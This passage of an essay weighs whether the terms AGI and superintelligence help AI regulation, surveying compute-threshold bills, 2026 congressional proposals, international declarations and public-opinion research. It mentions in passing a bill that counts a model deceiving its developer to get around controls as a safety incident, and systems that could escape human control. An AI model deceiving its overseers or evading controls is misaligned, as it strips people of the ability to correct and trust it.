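- operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives
- "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks"
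- potentially change its own functions in ways that could plausibly escape human control

The second condition is nearly the same as Rounds's definition of AGI, so an AI that only matched people could count as superintelligence under this bill if it also met the other two conditions. President Trump's renaming order has since given federal agencies an even looser usage.

Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a company's duties would depend on how much computation it used to train a model, not on the senators' definition of superintelligence. Developers would have to submit any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to testing by the Department of Energy. A developer that refused, or that released such a model without taking part, would pay at least $1 million a day. Superintelligence comes up only in what the testers would study and report, including options for preventing it, such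 as "potential nationalization".

The choice makes sense because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computing power it will use, but nobody can confirm that a system matches people at most tasks until the system exists. However, developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing, so a fixed number gradually stops being a good way to identify the most dangerous models. The bill would let the Secretary of Energy propose a replacement, subject to a vote in Congress.

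A law that did depend on the word AGI would also change which definition developers wanted. Under the Microsoft contract, OpenAI stood to gain from a loose definition that its systems would soon meet. If reaching AGI brought inspections and fines, OpenAI and every other developer would prefer the strictest definition available, and they could easily find an eminent scientist who held it. Huang's customers, for example, could have cited Marcus's doubts about Huang's announcement in their defence.

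### The American proposals in late 2026

More recent bills define the harms they cover rather than a type of machine. In the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026), a "catastrophic risk" is one in which a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The bill's "critical safety incidents" include a model being stolen and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

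The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares another federal draft, the Great American AI Act, with laws in California and New York. The state laws count deaths and damage only if they come from a single incident, and the draft doesn't specify whether they must. Harm that built up over many small attacks might therefore count under the draft but not under the state laws.

Many researchers worry most about AI systems that can research and develop their successors by themselves. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill announced by Rep. Whitesides's office, would direct the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to track how far systems can do this, without anyone having to decide whether they are AGI. The bill responds to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for international work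 on ways to slow automated AI development.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals before it, none of which had become law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, in Lori Trahan's revised version, has no binding federal safety standards.
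- **The MONITOR Act**, from Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican among its three sponsors, would place government testers inside the companies.

The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. Hashim thinks this would in effect let the government ban fully automated AI research. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into force, which he considers a very long wait at the present pace. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Despite the body's grand name, its order applies to existing companies and the models they are already building.

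Governments face the same choice in international statements, between describing present systems and using a grander word. At Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration on "frontier AI", meaning highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". What counts as frontier AI under this definition changes as the technology does. The definition does not commit signatories to a view about human intelligence, and governments as far apart as the United States and China could easily sign the declaration.

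In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it, as did politicians of the left and right, clergy, actors and eventually more than 100,000 others.

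If the statement's ban became law, it would have to stop developers before superintelligence exists, but testers can apply the statement's definition only to a finished system. Regulators would need an earlier sign, such as the amount of computing power or the share of AI research that machines do, and that sign would become the rule in practice. This doesn't undermine the statement itself, because its signatories were asking for a prohibition in principle. Fewer actors would probably have signed a petition against training runs above a certain number of calculations.

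### Whether the word makes dangers look distant

Some people who want action on AI risk think that terms such as AGI and superintelligence hinder it. They fear that if the public believes danger begins only with a superhuman machine, every silly chatbot mistake will look like proof that the danger is remote. They also worry that images of superhuman machines make every warning sound like a film plot, so people dismiss the sensible ones too.

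Events in the summer of 2026 give good reason to take the first worry seriously. The Hugging Face break-in and the tests that led OpenAI to restrict Astra both involved systems that hardly anyone called AGI, so anyone waiting for AGI to arrive before paying attention would have missed them.

Some evidence suggests that talk of AI catastrophe doesn't reduce concern about present harms. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported on experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some headlines warned of catastrophe, while others described existing harms, such as bias, or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about existing harms, which remained the greater concern. The experiments tested only brief exposure to headlines and did not compare the word AGI with alternatives.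 Still, if warnings of catastrophe easily distracted people from existing harms, the experiments should have shown some sign of it.

The second worry, about science fiction, has even less evidence behind it. President Trump, for example, promoted the name "super intelligence" and dismissed the warnings in the same speech. He seems to have believed in a superhuman machine but rejected the idea that it was dangerous.

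The opposing argument is that people rally round a single striking word, not a table of thresholds. The defence act is a small example. Congress had taken AGI out of the committee's name and dropped the definition, but DefenseScoop still used the term in its headline, *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). A journalist evidently thought readers would be more likely to click on AGI than on "AI Futures". But readers of a defence technology site are more likely than most to know the term. Most of the public can't say what the letters stand for, so AGI isn't vivid to them, while the meaning of "superintelligence" is at least clear from the word itself.

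Events may matter more than either. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders to demand binding safety standards. They called the risks from the most advanced systems catastrophic and "plausibly existential" without using the term AGI, and cited that summer's incidents and whistleblowers' accounts. A day earlier, Solender (2026) had reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill.

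### Replacing the term

The contract, the Charter and the bills support the case for replacing the term AGI for safety purposes. Wherever a consequence had to depend on the term, the people responsible either dropped the term or tied the consequence to something else. The most harmful abilities may also appear before any system that deserves to be called AGI.

A new term isn't necessarily more precise. The Decoder reports that Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, then set a goal with his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would define what that means when they got there. "Powerful AI", the term Amodei prefers, avoids the associations with films but is no more exact unless it comes with his full description. OpenAI's cyber threshold is useful because of its two sentences of conditions, which would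 work as well under any name.

The best reason for keeping a general term like AGI is that lists of specific dangers leave some out. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to undo. Those are sensible rules for deciding what to test before a release, but they exclude a slow loss of jobs, which is neither sudden nor easy to trace to one model. They also exclude a danger that Altman himself puts near the top of his principles, that power will end up with "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". Because that danger comes from the whole range of what a system can do, a regulator who checked only for risks in biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement could miss it.

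People worried about concentration of power can name that danger directly, which is clearer than saying "AGI". But general ability also creates dangers that nobody has thought to list. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks of this kind have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, so a danger missing from a company's list may also be missing from the law. The EU's "general-purpose" category is one way to guard against that, because it imposes some duties on every broad model before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

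Hardly any research directly addresses whether a different word would make people more or less concerned. Markus Langer and colleagues found in 2022 that people's trust in a decision-making system, and how complex they thought it was, depended partly on whether the researchers called it an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. The study doesn't show whether the term "AGI" would make people more or less worried, and trust in a program that sorts job applications differs from fear of a superhuman one.

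Pollsters would learn almost nothing about how the federal renaming affected public worry by comparing answers from before and after 29 September. In the same few weeks, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, company leaders called for a slowdown, and AI shares began to fall, and any of these could have changed how worried people were. A pollster would learn much more, for the price of an ordinary survey, by asking half of a sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence" on the same day and in otherwise identical words.
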